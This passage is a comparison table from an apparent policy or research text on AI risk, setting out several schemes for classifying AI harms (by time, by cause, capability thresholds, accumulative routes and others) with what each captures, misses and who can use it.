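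The table compares these approaches with sorting by time and with sorting by cause, the method of the International AI Safety Report.

| Scheme | What it captures | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, mid and long term | Roughly when people expect a harm | Probability, severity, how long the harm lasts and how long a remedy takes | Legislators and journalists who need a simple overview |
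| Cause (malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks) | Whether to focus on users, the model or society | When the harm may come and how bad it would be | Regulators and companies deciding who should act |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions | Why people disagree, and the lasting effects of present systems | Probability, interactions between harms and the time a remedy takes | Researchers and funders looking for neglected subjects |
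| Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative routes | How smaller harms might combine into a catastrophe | The probability of collapse and the point at which it becomes irreversible | Regulators who share data across sectors, and researchers who can test the model |
| Capability thresholds | When a developer should add safeguards, whatever the year | Bias, job losses and other harms that depend on adoption | Developers, and inspectors if they have access to the evidence |
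| Baum's medium-term hypothesis | Subjects that both camps have reason to study | Which risks to tackle first, and whether the camps will cooperate | Funders and organisers of joint research |
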